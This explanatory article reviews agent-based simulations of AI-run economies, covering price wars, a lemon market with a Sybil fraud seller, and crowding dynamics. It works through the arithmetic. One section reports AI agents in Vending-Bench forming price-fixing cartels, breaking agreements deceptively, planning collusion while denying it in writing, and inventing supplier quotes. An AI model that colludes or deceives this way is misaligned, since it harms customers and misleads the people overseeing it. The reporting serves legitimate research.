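# Agent-based simulation of AI economies: what makes their markets collapse and what keeps them stable

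## What a simulated AI economy is and what counts as collapse

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many agents follow their own rules, and their interactions determine the state of the whole economy. Many standard economic models instead assume one "representative" household or firm and solve for an equilibrium, where supply matches demand. Agent-based models make neither assumption. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, describes building the economy from the bottom up out of households and firms that differ from one another. These models don't guarantee that firms survive or that goods sell, so they are suited to studying how markets break down. In a simulated AI economy, some or all of the buyers, sellers and producers are AI agents, and researchers observe whether trade lasts.

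### One round of a small market

In a simple example, three bakers, A, B and C, sell the same loaf to ten buyers. Each baker starts with $12 in cash, bakes to order, can make six loaves a round, and pays $1 for the flour in each loaf and $3 a round in rent. Each buyer wants one loaf a round and will pay up to $3. Last round all three charged $2. At that price, the bakers together can barely cover their rent, since ten loaves bring in $10 after paying for flour and the three rents total $9.

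Each baker now observes the other prices and its own sales, then decides what to charge. A cuts its price to $1.70, C cuts to $1.80, and B stays at $2. When trading starts, buyers go to the cheapest baker with bread left, so A sells six loaves, C sells four and B sells none. After paying their costs, A is up $1.20, C is up $0.20 and B is down $3. Last, any agent that has run out of cash leaves the market. B still has $9, so nobody leaves yet, but if prices stay the same, B will leave after the fourth round.

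B may undercut the others, and they may cut their prices in response. At $1.50, a baker who sells all six loaves earns just enough to cover the rent, and below that even a baker who sells out loses money. This price war would result from each of the three bakers doing what pays at the moment, without anyone having programmed it into the market.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly and quickly agents shift towards whatever currently pays best, and the modeller can set it. To raise it, the modeller could let bakers change prices every round instead of every tenth, allow cuts of 30 cents instead of 3, or have buyers switch bakers over a one-cent difference. The modeller can also set resource asymmetry, which means unequal starting wealth, computing power, information or skill among agents. If A starts with $60 and the others with $12, A can go twenty rounds without a sale, while B and C can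 go four. In a simulation, the modeller can change one of these settings while holding the other fixed, which is rarely possible in a real market.

### Rules, rewards and language models

The bakers need some way to decide, and the choice determines both what the simulation costs and what anyone can learn from it.

The oldest way for an agent to make decisions is to follow a fixed rule, such as "cut the price by 5% if sales fell". Each decision takes a few arithmetic operations, so an ordinary computer can run thousands of agents thousands of times, and a modeller can trace a crash back to the rule that produced it. According to *LLMs4All*, however, such rules are rigid, need expert calibration and do not represent real human behaviour well. In *Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware Llm-Driven Generative System* (2026), replacing a small set of rules with a larger, conditional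 one raised the score for realistic volatility from 51.8% to 60.5%, but the larger set still caught only 49.3% of yearly turning points and 29.5% of daily ones. The paper proposes an alternative that uses language models, so there was little incentive to find the best possible rules.

Agents can also learn by reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and gradually comes to favour the ones that score well. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, used this method to build three kinds of trader that differed only in their reward. One kind learned to exploit price differences, another to manipulate the market, and the third to follow the herd. Learning agents can find strategies that nobody wrote down, but they must be trained before the experiment, and their strategies are hard to interpret because they are encoded in a large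 set of numbers. To find out which signals the traders were reacting to, Zheng had to use a separate attribution method that estimates how much each input contributed to a decision.

An LLM agent uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to turn a description of the market into an action. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes such agents as reasoning in language, holding explicit beliefs about the economy, remembering their own histories and revising their strategies on reflection. Li and colleagues published an early example, EconAgent, in 2024. *Shachi* (2025), a software framework for such simulations, reran it with 100 agents over 240 simulated months. The agents start with different skills and wealth and decide how much to work and consume. A government and a central bank follow fixed rules to collect taxes and adjust interest rates.

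All this reasoning is expensive. *SimCity* (2025), a simulation of a growing city with LLM agents, reports that one step uses about 800,000 tokens (the word fragments providers bill for) and costs roughly $0.25, while a standard run of 180 steps costs around $180. These prices are inconsistent, since 180 steps at $0.25 each would cost $45, but at either price a thousand runs would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars. Running the model on one's own hardware avoids these fees but can be slow. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a simulation with a small open model on eight graphics processors, increasing the number of agents from 3 to 1,000 cut the speed from 1.16 steps a second to 0.05. At that rate, a run of 240 steps takes 80 minutes and a thousand runs take about eight weeks.

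LLM runs can also be hard to interpret. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* points out that the language model stays fixed throughout, so the agents acquire no lasting new skills or tools however long the simulation runs. The results also depend partly on which model is used. When the *Shachi* researchers swapped one language model for another in EconAgent, every model produced visible shifts in the economic indicators, but the collective behaviour differed between models. A collapse in an LLM economy may therefore result from how markets work or from the particular model used, and a researcher who tests only one model cannot tell which.

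### Five ways to call a market dead

Collapse here means a lasting loss of the economy's function, measured by an outcome that is defined in advance and varies by study. Work on price wars tends to use the bankruptcy rate, the share of firms that run out of cash and leave the market during a simulation. In Mark-0, a macroeconomic model of firms and households, collapse means full unemployment. Other simulations end when agents exhaust a shared resource, when every agent has died, or when trade stops.

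The same run can count as a collapse by one of these measures and not by another. Suppose the bakers' price war bankrupts B and C, and A, the only baker left, charges $3 and sells its six loaves. Suppose also that the flour comes from a field that regrows enough for eight loaves a round, that each baker employs only itself, and that buyers who never get bread die.

| Outcome | The bakers' market after the price war | Collapsed? |
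|---|---|---|
| Mass bankruptcy | Two of three bakers gone | Yes |
| Full unemployment | Two of three out of work | Not fully |
| Exhausted resource | Six loaves a round, so the field recovers; ten were draining it | No, healthier than before |
| Death of all agents | Up to four buyers starve, six live | No |
| End of trade | Six sales a round, and A earns $9 | No |

A study of competition would report a disaster and a study of soil a recovery, and both would be right.

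Zheng's simulated traders also show that the ranking of dangerous agents can depend on whether a regulator counts episodes of market stress or measures how long they last. The herd-followers produced the most frequent but shortest episodes, while the manipulators produced the fewest and longest. The traders operate on automated market makers, which are trading venues where a formula sets the price, and the hypotheses came from a pilot on hourly data for three cryptocurrencies. The study is a single-author preprint about stress from which markets recover, so it provides little evidence about how often markets fail permanently.

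A simulation can only show that a market lasted until the run stopped, so one that looks stable at step 180 may still fail by step 500.

Many of these studies also report inequality, nearly always as the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) towards 1 (one agent has everything). To compute it, take the gap in wealth between every pair of agents, add the gaps up, and divide by the number of agents squared times their average wealth:

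G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (n² · x̄), with each pair counted once.

Suppose four agents own $1, $2, $3 and $14. The differences in wealth between the six pairs of agents are 1, 2, 13, 1, 12 and 11, which add up to 40. To get the Gini coefficient, we divide this sum by the number of agents squared times their average wealth of $5, so it is 40 / (4² × 5) = 0.5. The coefficient would be 0 if each agent owned $5, and 0.75 if one agent owned all $20, because the maximum with n agents is 1 − 1/n. Gini coefficients from very small simulations are therefore not directly comparable with national statistics.

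A high Gini coefficient does not mean a market has collapsed, since a very unequal market may keep trading briskly for as long as the simulation runs. A low coefficient can also hide bankruptcies. Once A is the only baker with any money, the coefficient among the three bakers is 0.67, but if the modeller drops bankrupt firms from the data, only A remains and the coefficient is 0, which is perfect equality. A fall in inequality is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the study counts bankrupt firms.

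### Runs, seeds and maps

A run is one execution of a simulation. Most simulations include random events, such as which buyer reaches which baker first. The seed is a number that fixes these events, so the same program with the same seed produces the same result. When a simulation uses a commercial language model, the seed usually fixes only the simulation's own random events, and the model may still answer differently from one run to the next.

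A single run can show that a collapse is possible, but estimating how often collapses happen requires an ensemble, a large set of runs that differ in parameters, seeds or rules. *SimCity* ran its experiment three times with the same settings but different seeds and found the same broad patterns each time. Three runs are decent evidence for a pattern that appears in nearly every run, but they can easily miss a rare crash. If one run in fifty collapses, three runs will include no collapse 94% of the time.

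With enough runs, a researcher can draw a phase diagram, a map showing which kind of long-run outcome each region of parameter values produces. For the bakers, one axis might be how fast prices change and the other their starting cash. All three bakers might survive in one region and only one in another. A tipping point is a parameter value at which a small change switches the economy from one kind of outcome to another, so it lies on the border between regions.

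### Why researchers ask this about AI agents

Economists simulated market failures long before chatbots existed, but the recent interest comes from the prospect that AI agents will do a good deal of real trading. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind researchers, sets out this concern most fully. It defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another, and it classifies such economies by origin and permeability. An emergent economy grows unplanned as people adopt agents, while an intentional one is designed for a purpose. Permeability is the extent to which the agent economy and the human economy can affect each other. A simulation on a researcher's server is intentional and impermeable, while an emergent and fully permeable economy amounts to AI agents taking part in the existing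 human one.

Tomašev and colleagues expect something close to that emergent, permeable kind unless people act to change course. They assume this rather than show it, but they argue that the default would be hard to leave because no single actor controls permeability. Sealing off the agent economy, even partly, would take coordination among many parties, and they add that a completely sealed one would be useless.

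They base their warning about systemic risk on high-frequency trading, where algorithms much simpler than today's agents already act faster than people can react. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is widely thought to have driven a sudden plunge in US share prices, and argue that a similar event in a permeable agent economy could spill over into the real economy. The precedent is weaker than it first looks, because prices recovered most of the loss the same afternoon, so the crash was not a collapse by the standard of lasting loss. It does show that such a failure can be over before people have decided what to do.

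The warning about inequality concerns differences in capability between agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. They expect this gap to matter more than differences between human negotiators do, because agents can make many more deals.

A small market with real goods supports the basic effect. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude agents trade the belongings of 69 employees. Each employee had a $100 budget, and no human intervened once trading began. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and honoured the deals from only one. In two versions, it randomly gave some participants a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, while the median price in the market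 was $12. Participants did not notice the difference, rating the fairness of deals by the two models at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic's staff, and the market was designed to be friendly. In the sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), employees exchanged books instead of selling things, and the researchers reran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. The choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

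Agents have also begun to trade outside such experiments. According to The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade*, agents for Bank of New York Mellon and Microsoft negotiated the price of a US Treasury trade, and humans approved it before it went through. Such approval is a guardrail that makes an agent economy less permeable, but it would often be impossible at the speeds Tomašev and colleagues have in mind.

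Simulations are useful evidence about AI economies only if the simulated agents behave like the ones that will do the trading. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a chapter for a handbook of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), examines whether economists' models of humans predict what AI agents do, individually and in groups. There are reasons to think they do. Developers build AI systems to pursue objectives with the means available, which is how textbooks describe economic agents. Some experiments also find that language models choose much as textbooks predict, or deviate in ways that people do too.

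Hadfield and Koh resist the conclusion. They argue that the evidence on AI behaviour is thin, that some of it casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences, and that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next. Small differences from human behaviour can also grow when many agents respond to one another. And since developers cannot fully specify what they want an agent to do, nobody can be sure what a given agent is optimising. In their example, AI agents buy on people's behalf and sometimes misjudge what those people want. Prices still reflect real wants if the market is large and the errors are independent and average out to zero. If the agents share a bias, the errors add up and prices no longer reflect what people want.

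*LLMs4All* values LLM agents as more lifelike stand-ins for people, and critics can fairly reply that a chatbot is not a household. That objection is much weaker for a market whose participants will be chatbots. Using older agent-based models then needs more justification, because their rules imitate human firms and consumers. The narrower problem with an LLM simulation is that it tests only the LLMs used in it, and developers replace theirs every few months.

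## Price wars and fraud that break a market

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) uses real language models in two simulated markets that fail in different ways. In the first, The Crash, firms undercut one another until most of them go bankrupt, much like in the bakers' price war. In the second, The Lemon Market, one dishonest seller hides behind many names. The paper is a preprint, and Crow had submitted the work a month earlier as a Princeton senior thesis, also titled *Agent Bazaar* (2026).

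### The arithmetic of The Crash

Five firms, each an LLM agent, sell one identical good for 365 simulated days. Every day each firm sets a price and buys stock. It knows its own cash, stock and last three days of results, and it sees yesterday's prices at a sample of its rivals. Then the buyers arrive, 30 a day on average. They are simple programs that look at a limited number of firms and buy from the cheapest one they see. A firm's profit for the day is

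profit = price × units sold − 1 × units bought − 2 − 0.05 × cash

Stock costs $1 a unit, overhead is $2 a day, and the last term is a daily charge of 5% of the firm's cash. Each firm starts with $500 and leaves permanently if its cash falls below zero. Karten and colleagues don't describe any new firms replacing those that leave.

Suppose the five firms share the buyers equally and each buys exactly what it sells. A firm then sells six units a day and needs to earn 33 cents on each to cover its overhead, so it breaks even at a price of about $1.33, before the charge on cash. The charge shrinks as the cash does, so it doesn't change the break-even price in the long run, but it does reduce the firm's reserves. To keep its opening $500 intact, the firm would need a price of $5.50. At $2, its cash falls until the charge equals its daily profit of $4, at a balance of $80.

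A firm can also fail without selling at a loss. A firm that buys and sells nothing pays $27 on the first day, $25 of which is the charge on cash. After t days it has 540 × 0.95ᵗ − 40 dollars left, which drops below zero on day 51. Without the charge, its money would last 250 days. Later in the year, a firm whose balance has settled at $80 survives only about three weeks without customers.

### How much of the crash is built in

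Karten and colleagues vary whether each buyer compares one, three or all five firms. This setting matters a great deal. If the five firms all charge different prices and never run out of stock, simple counting gives these average daily sales:

| Firms each buyer compares | Cheapest firm | Second | Third | Fourth | Dearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
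| 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Price has no effect on sales when each buyer sees only one firm, but when buyers see all five, the cheapest firm takes every customer, even if it is cheaper by only a cent. The other four sell nothing, and if the order of prices stays the same, they have all failed by day 51, a bankruptcy rate of 0.80. This can happen even when every firm charges well above break-even, for example $2.00, $2.01, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.04.

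When each buyer compares three firms, the two most expensive firms still sell nothing, because any buyer who sees one of them also sees a cheaper one. Once those two have gone, every buyer sees all three remaining firms, so the cheapest takes the whole market. If the order of prices stays fixed and buyers look only at firms still in business, the result is the same 0.80, reached later.

Stock-outs could soften this. Karten and colleagues don't say what buyers do when the cheapest firm sells out. If those buyers leave without buying, the more expensive firms gain nothing. If they move on to the next cheapest firm, the outcome depends on how much each firm stocks. When buyers see all five firms and each firm stocks 15 units, two firms get customers and three fail, a failure rate of 0.60. With ten units each, three survive and two fail. With six units each, all five sell out on an average day,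 and being cheapest brings no extra sales. But the rules allow firms to stock more than this, and the cheapest firm can easily afford to, since 30 units cost $30 and it starts with $500.

When buyers see every firm's offer, the market's rules can cause most of the bankruptcies. Firms avoid this if they charge exactly the same price and buyers choose among them at random, if they take turns being cheapest, or if the cheapest firm keeps running out of stock and its customers go elsewhere. Whether any of this happens depends on how the agents behave.

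### What the three models did

With no intervention and with buyers comparing three firms, the bankruptcy rate was 0.87 for firms run by Gemini 3 Flash, 0.67 for those run by GPT 5.4 and zero for those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Karten and colleagues, the Gemini firms undercut one another to below unit cost, and the survivor then raised its price to 3.42 times cost. Prices in GPT's markets ended at 3.69 times cost. Sonnet's firms settled at 1.94 times cost and barely changed their prices.

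At that price, with equal shares and no unsold stock, a Sonnet firm's cash would settle at about $73, so even in the healthy market every firm loses most of its opening money to the cash charge. Sonnet's result is the most informative of the three because it shows that collapse isn't inevitable under these rules when buyers compare three firms. Every firm survived, so the Sonnet agents must have kept their prices close enough together, or changed places in the price ranking often enough, that no firm went without customers for long.

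Each of these rates comes from three runs with different seeds, covering 15 firms in total, so a single firm changes the rate by 0.067. Firms in the same run don't have independent outcomes, because one firm's price cut takes customers from the others, so the effective sample size is closer to three than to 15.

The difference between Gemini and Sonnet still holds. Gemini's rate of 0.87 is 13 firms out of 15, so every Gemini run lost at least three of its five firms and at least one run lost all five, while no Sonnet run lost any. Three runs per model can't show a clearer separation than this, although shuffling the six runs at random would still produce it one time in twenty. GPT's ten failures could all come from two runs, so its difference from Sonnet is probably real but less certain. The gap between Gemini and GPT is three firms and could easily be chance.

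### Instructing firms to hold their prices

Karten and colleagues then replaced some of the ordinary firms with Stabilizing Firms. These run on the same models but have an extra prompt that tells them never to sell below cost, including overhead, not to match rivals' price cuts, and to buy only the stock they expect to sell. The prompt also shows each firm its best past days.

When buyers saw only one firm each, three price-holders out of five firms were enough to lower the bankruptcy rate to 0.20 for Gemini and 0.13 for the other two models. Those rates represent three bankrupt firms and two, so the models don't meaningfully differ here. No firm can lose customers to a cheaper rival in this setting, so the remaining failures must come from firms that priced too low or bought too much stock.

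When buyers compared three firms, three price-holders did not prevent widespread failure, and the bankruptcy rate was above 0.80 for both Gemini and GPT. Karten and colleagues write that price-holders reduce bankruptcies across all models, but GPT's rate started at 0.67, so in this setting its firms did no better with three price-holders and possibly worse. The table above suggests a reason. Two ordinary firms that undercut the rest take 27 of the 30 buyers, leaving three buyers for the three firms that hold their prices. The rate dropped to 0.07, or one firm in 15, only when all five Gemini firms held their prices. A fall from 13 failures to one is far too large to attribute to the small sample.

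When buyers compared all five firms, even five price-holders did not prevent widespread bankruptcy. Every model's bankruptcy rate stayed above 0.65, meaning at least ten bankruptcies out of 15. For Sonnet this was a reversal, because it had no bankruptcies when buyers compared three firms, even without special instructions. Its prices also became the most volatile in the experiment.

Karten and colleagues find it counterintuitive that more visibility makes outcomes worse, and they suggest that firms optimise more aggressively when they see more of their competitors' prices. That may be so, and over-strong adaptation can destabilise markets more generally. But the number of prices each buyer sees is enough to explain the result, without any change in how the firms reason. If five firms refuse to follow a rival's price down and each charges a slightly different price, buyers who see all five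 prices will all choose the cheapest firm. An instruction not to match price cuts can therefore bankrupt a firm when buyers see everything, even though it protects the firm when they see little.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to real shops. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out differentiated goods, and they expect real complexity to amplify the failures. Differentiated goods seem more likely to reduce them, because a one-cent price cut no longer moves every buyer if the five products differ in taste, size or delivery time.

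### Training a firm to hold the market up

Because prompts failed in the harder settings, Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, on simulated markets against a frozen copy of itself. Over the training, market survival rose from 21% to 87%, and the average price settled near $2. Survival among the ordinary firms, which were not trained, rose from 0% to 68%. The researchers call this the key result because it suggests that trained firms protect their competitors too.

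Trained firms could plausibly help ordinary firms survive by not cutting their prices. If a trained firm stays at $2, an ordinary firm can charge $1.60, win most of the customers and still make money. The ordinary firms are frozen copies that can't learn, so any rise in their survival would have to come from their surroundings.

The size of the rise is much less certain. Training started in the easiest setting, where all five firms had the price-holding prompt, and the program added ordinary firms only after survival passed 60%. The training markets would have had no ordinary firms at the start, so the opening 0% may be the score of an empty group, or it may come from a separate test that Karten and colleagues don't describe.

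The training markets also lasted just 32 days. Under the published settings, a firm that does nothing still has about $65 at the end of that time, so any firm that failed must have lost more money than an idle one, for example by selling far below cost or piling up stock it couldn't sell. Early in training, 79% of firms failed even though all five had instructions to hold their prices. These failures look more like the mistakes of a small model that can't yet run a shop than like a price war, and some of what the model learned in training may have been ordinary bookkeeping. Surviving 32 days is also weak evidence that a firm would survive a year.

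By the middle of training, the model was handling markets where three of the five firms were price-holders. Karten and colleagues describe it as outnumbered at that stage, although price-holders were the majority. A useful comparison would replace the trained model with a one-line program that always charges $2. If ordinary firms survived just as often alongside the program, the benefit would come from the fixed price, not from the training.

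### One seller behind many names

The Lemon Market can break without a price war. In it, twelve LLM sellers offer used cars to twelve LLM buyers over 50 rounds. Each car is poor, fair, good or mint, and only the seller knows which. Each buyer sees up to five random listings with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, then bids on one or passes. After a purchase, the buyer learns the car's true quality and can vote the seller up or down. A seller's reputation is the share of upvotes among the last ten votes.

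The fraud is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. A single dishonest agent runs several of the twelve seller accounts and writes in a different style for each. All of its cars are poor, but it advertises them as better. When an account's reputation drops below 0.3, the agent abandons it and opens a new one, which starts at 0.8. In the simulation, a poor car is worth $5,000 to the buyer, and mint cars sell for $42,500 to $50,000. A buyer who pays $45,000 for a poor car advertised as mint loses $40,000.

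The name comes from the economist George Akerlof's account of markets for "lemons", or bad used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer a price between what the two are worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell, so the average quality falls, buyers offer less, and in the worst case trade stops.

Simulated buyers resisted fraud better than that story suggests. When three of the twelve seller accounts were fraudulent, those three took less than 5% of all revenue. When nine were fraudulent, they made up three quarters of the sellers but took only 10% to 17% of revenue, depending on which model did the buying, so most of the fraud failed. Gemini buyers lost the least. The fraudulent accounts' reputations also fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 while honest sellers' stayed near perfect, though according to Karten and colleagues ordinary buyers didn't use that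 difference systematically.

The market did shrink as fraud increased. Bids fell from about ten a round with three fake accounts to six with nine. Karten and colleagues attribute this to buyers not bidding on suspicious listings. But the number of honest sellers also fell, from nine to three, because each fake account takes an honest seller's place. Some buyers may not have bid because they saw no honest car at a decent price. A run with three honest sellers and no fraudulent ones would show how much of the fall is due to distrust.

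The market also could not complete Akerlof's spiral, in which honest sellers leave, because the published design does not let them leave. Buyers lost money and traded less, but trade continued, so the damage fell short of collapse.

Making buyers more sceptical helped somewhat. A prompt called the Skeptical Guardian gives buyers the usual price range for each quality, warns them that some sellers lie, and tells them to check the description against the price and the seller's reputation. In a market with six fake accounts and Gemini buyers, it cut the fraudsters' share of revenue by about 30% while trading volume held up. The buyers' average result improved from a heavy loss to roughly break-even.

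Training added less here than in The Crash. The trained buyer recognised 92% of fraudulent listings, up from 88%, and still bought 11% of them. A buyer can catch every fraud by rejecting every listing, and the trained buyer accepted honest offers only 17% to 33% of the time. Honest sellers might struggle to find customers if all twelve buyers were this cautious, but the training placed only one trained buyer among eleven ordinary ones.

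### A score without a price in it

Karten and colleagues rank models across both markets by averaging four scores: stability (few bankruptcies and steady prices), integrity (fraud detected and avoided), welfare and profit. Their trained model ranks first of 20 with 0.79. The much larger Hermes 3 405B scores 0.72, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet 4.6, 0.47 for the untrained Qwen model and 0.38 for GPT 5.4. Larger models don't always rank higher, since Mistral 7B beats Gemma 3 27B.

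The combined score is relative to the best model tested in each category. Suppose the most profitable model earns $70 a day and another earns $35, so their profit scores are 1 and 0.5. If a third model that earns $140 is added, those scores drop to 0.5 and 0.25, even though the first two models behave as before. A score of 0.79 therefore doesn't mean that a market is 79% safe. The winning model also had an advantage because it was trained towards much the same goals that the score measures.

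The definition of "welfare" matters even more for collapse. Welfare is the survival rate of the market, so bankruptcies count twice, and no part of the score measures how much buyers pay. A price-fixing cartel of five firms that charged $4 forever would therefore do very well on stability, welfare and profit.

### The opposite failure

Several models have chosen to fix prices when they could talk to their competitors. The evidence comes mostly from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets a vending machine, $500 and one simulated year, and pays $2 a day for the location. Andon Labs tells the model that only its final bank balance counts. A competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several models' machines at the same location. The agents can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each one individually.

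Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a February 2026 round in which Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated prices with its rivals and bottled water rose to $3. By June, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models in its arena round to propose price collusion, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12, and that Fable 5 once rejected a cartel in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices.

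In a July round, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Inc. Russia reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for a bottle of water that cost $1.50. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus matched the $2.14 price. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that it penalise Opus for breaking the agreement. The management accepted complaints but never acted on any. Over six games, Opus broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one.

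Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports the newest round, in which the three models played four games and none of them colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 still behaved dishonestly in other ways, inventing competing quotes to get lower prices from suppliers and refusing refunds to customers.

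The lack of a cartel did not lead to a crash either. Each model started with $500, and on average GPT-6 Sol finished with $10,530, Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. Competition seems to have reduced their earnings, as all three had earned more when running a machine alone, almost $4,000 more in GPT-6 Sol's case.

The number of games was small, and the opponents changed from round to round along with the model being studied. The models also knew they were in a simulation. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers regard the results as individual observations, not enough to rank models confidently by trustworthiness. The rounds do show that current models can form cartels without being told to, and that a newer version of a model may stop doing so.

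Algorithms were fixing prices in simulations before language models could. Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published the best-known result in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. Their agents used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. According to Karten and colleagues, these agents settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. Karten and colleagues present their own crash as the opposite problem.

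### What might decide between a price war and a cartel

Communication may explain part of the difference, because the arena agents could email one another and the Bazaar firms saw only prices, but it can't explain all of it. Calvano's agents and Sonnet's firms in The Crash kept prices up without communicating. The September models had email and did not collude.

The reward for undercutting probably matters more. If five Bazaar firms all charge $2 and share the buyers equally, each earns $6 a day before overhead. A firm that then cuts its price by a cent earns $5.94 if each buyer sees only one firm, $17.82 if buyers compare three and $29.70 if they compare all five. High prices are therefore easy to sustain when each buyer sees one firm, but the temptation to undercut grows with the number of firms buyers compare.

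The prospect of retaliation can keep a firm from undercutting its rivals, but the water agreement shows how weak that deterrent can be. If the three machines together sold 30 bottles a day, each would earn $6.50 a day at a price of $2.15. Sol could cut its price to $2.14, take all 30 sales and earn $19.20 for one day. Once the others matched the new price, each machine would earn $6.40 a day. Cheating would therefore bring in an extra $12.70 once and cost ten cents a day afterwards, so the losses would take 127 days to cancel the gain. If the others instead responded by selling at cost, Sol would lose $6.50 a day and the gain would be gone within two days. A cartel therefore needs members that punish cheating harshly and remember it for a long time. The Bazaar firms see three days of history, which is enough to notice a rival's price cut but hardly enough to learn that the resulting price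 war will ruin them in seven weeks.

The choice of agent also makes a large difference, and the evidence for this is more direct. Under identical rules in The Crash, Gemini ended with 13 bankruptcies and Sonnet with none. Karten and colleagues also cite 2021 work on older algorithms by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, in which design choices alone determined whether prices ended at the competitive or the monopoly level.

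Customers may end up paying above cost whether sellers fight a price war or form a cartel. In The Crash, prices stayed low only until the competitors were gone, and Gemini's survivor then charged 3.42 times cost. The July cartel's agreed price for water was 1.43 times cost.

Separating these explanations would require changing one thing at a time in a single market. An easy first test would be to give the five Bazaar firms an email account and change nothing else.

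## Why stronger optimisation can destabilise a market

In The Crash, buyers who all went to the cheapest firm could bankrupt the others. Such a rush can destabilise a market even when no seller undercuts another. If an option pays less as more agents choose it, agents seeking the best return can reduce that return by choosing the same option at the same time. A model with two options is enough to work out when this happens.

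### Two markets and one crowd

Suppose many stallholders decide each morning whether to set up at market A or market B. Let x be the share who choose A. Each stallholder earns a(1 − x) at A or ax at B, where a is the strength of crowding. If everyone goes to A, they each earn nothing, and a lone seller at B would earn a.

The stallholders choose by the logit rule, a standard formula for turning payoffs into choices:

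share choosing A = exp(β × payoff of A) / [exp(β × payoff of A) + exp(β × payoff of B)]

The parameter β, the intensity of choice, sets how sharply agents favour the better-paying option. At β = 0 they ignore payoffs and split evenly. If A pays $1 more than B, 73% of agents choose A when β = 1, and over 99% do when β = 5.

If the stallholders go by yesterday's payoffs, A's advantage is a(1 − 2x), and the share at A the next day is

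next x = 1 / (1 + exp(−βa(1 − 2x)))

If the crowd splits evenly today, it will split evenly again tomorrow, because both markets pay the same. The slope of the formula at x = ½, which is −βa/2, determines whether the crowd returns to an even split after a disturbance. If A has one percentage point too many today, it will have βa/2 points too few tomorrow. The error shrinks from day to day, making the even split stable, only if βa is below 2.

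Starting with 60% of the stallholders at A gives these shares:

| Day | βa = 1 | βa = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 45.0% | 16.8% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 99.97% |

The crowd settles when βa = 1, but when βa = 8 nearly everyone moves to the market that paid well yesterday, which makes it overcrowded. Average earnings are 2ax(1 − x), which is a/2 at the even split and less than a thousandth of a when the crowd flips at βa = 8. Average earnings fall gradually past the threshold. At βa = 2.5, the share of the crowd in one market alternates between 14% and 86%, and average earnings are about half of what an even split would pay.

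β and a appear only as a product, so doubling the stakes destabilises the market as much as doubling the agents' sensitivity. The stallholders can keep flipping forever without the market collapsing, because the model has no rent and no bankruptcy. Flipping leads to collapse only where a run of bad days does lasting damage, for instance by using up a firm's cash.

### Letting fewer agents move at once

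Now suppose only a fraction λ of the stallholders reconsider each morning while the others stay where they were. Then

next x = (1 − λ)x + λ / (1 + exp(−βa(1 − 2x)))

and the slope at the even split is 1 − λ − λβa/2, or 1 − λ(1 + βa/2). Errors die out if the slope lies between −1 and 1. It is always below 1, so the condition for stability is

λ(1 + βa/2) < 2

When everyone reconsiders, λ is 1 and the condition is the earlier one, βa below 2. When βa is 8, the market is stable as long as fewer than 40% reconsider each day. If a quarter reconsider, the share at A goes from 60% to 49.2% to 50.2% and settles near 50%. If half reconsider, the share keeps swinging, but only between 37% and 63%.

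Slower adjustment helps because stallholders who move later can see how earlier moves changed the payoffs. Optimisation pressure in this model therefore has two parts, β for how strongly agents respond and λ for how quickly. A market can stay stable at a higher value of one if the other is lower.

### When foresight costs money

The stallholders never look ahead, and they would avoid the crowd if they could foresee it. But Brock and Hommes (1997) showed in *A Rational Route to Randomness* that better forecasting may not solve the problem if forecasts cost money.

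Their example is a farm market where crops take one period to grow, so farmers must decide how much to plant before they know the price. A naive farmer assumes the last price will hold, which costs nothing. A rational farmer pays a fee each period and predicts the price exactly. Farmers switch between the two methods by applying the logit rule to last period's profits after the fee.

Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, works through a version with linear supply and demand. A $1 rise in price cuts demand by d units, and a $1 rise in the expected price raises supply by s units. If every farmer is naive, each price swing is s/d times as large as the last. In Hommes's example, s is 1.35 and d is 0.5, so the swings grow 2.7-fold each period.

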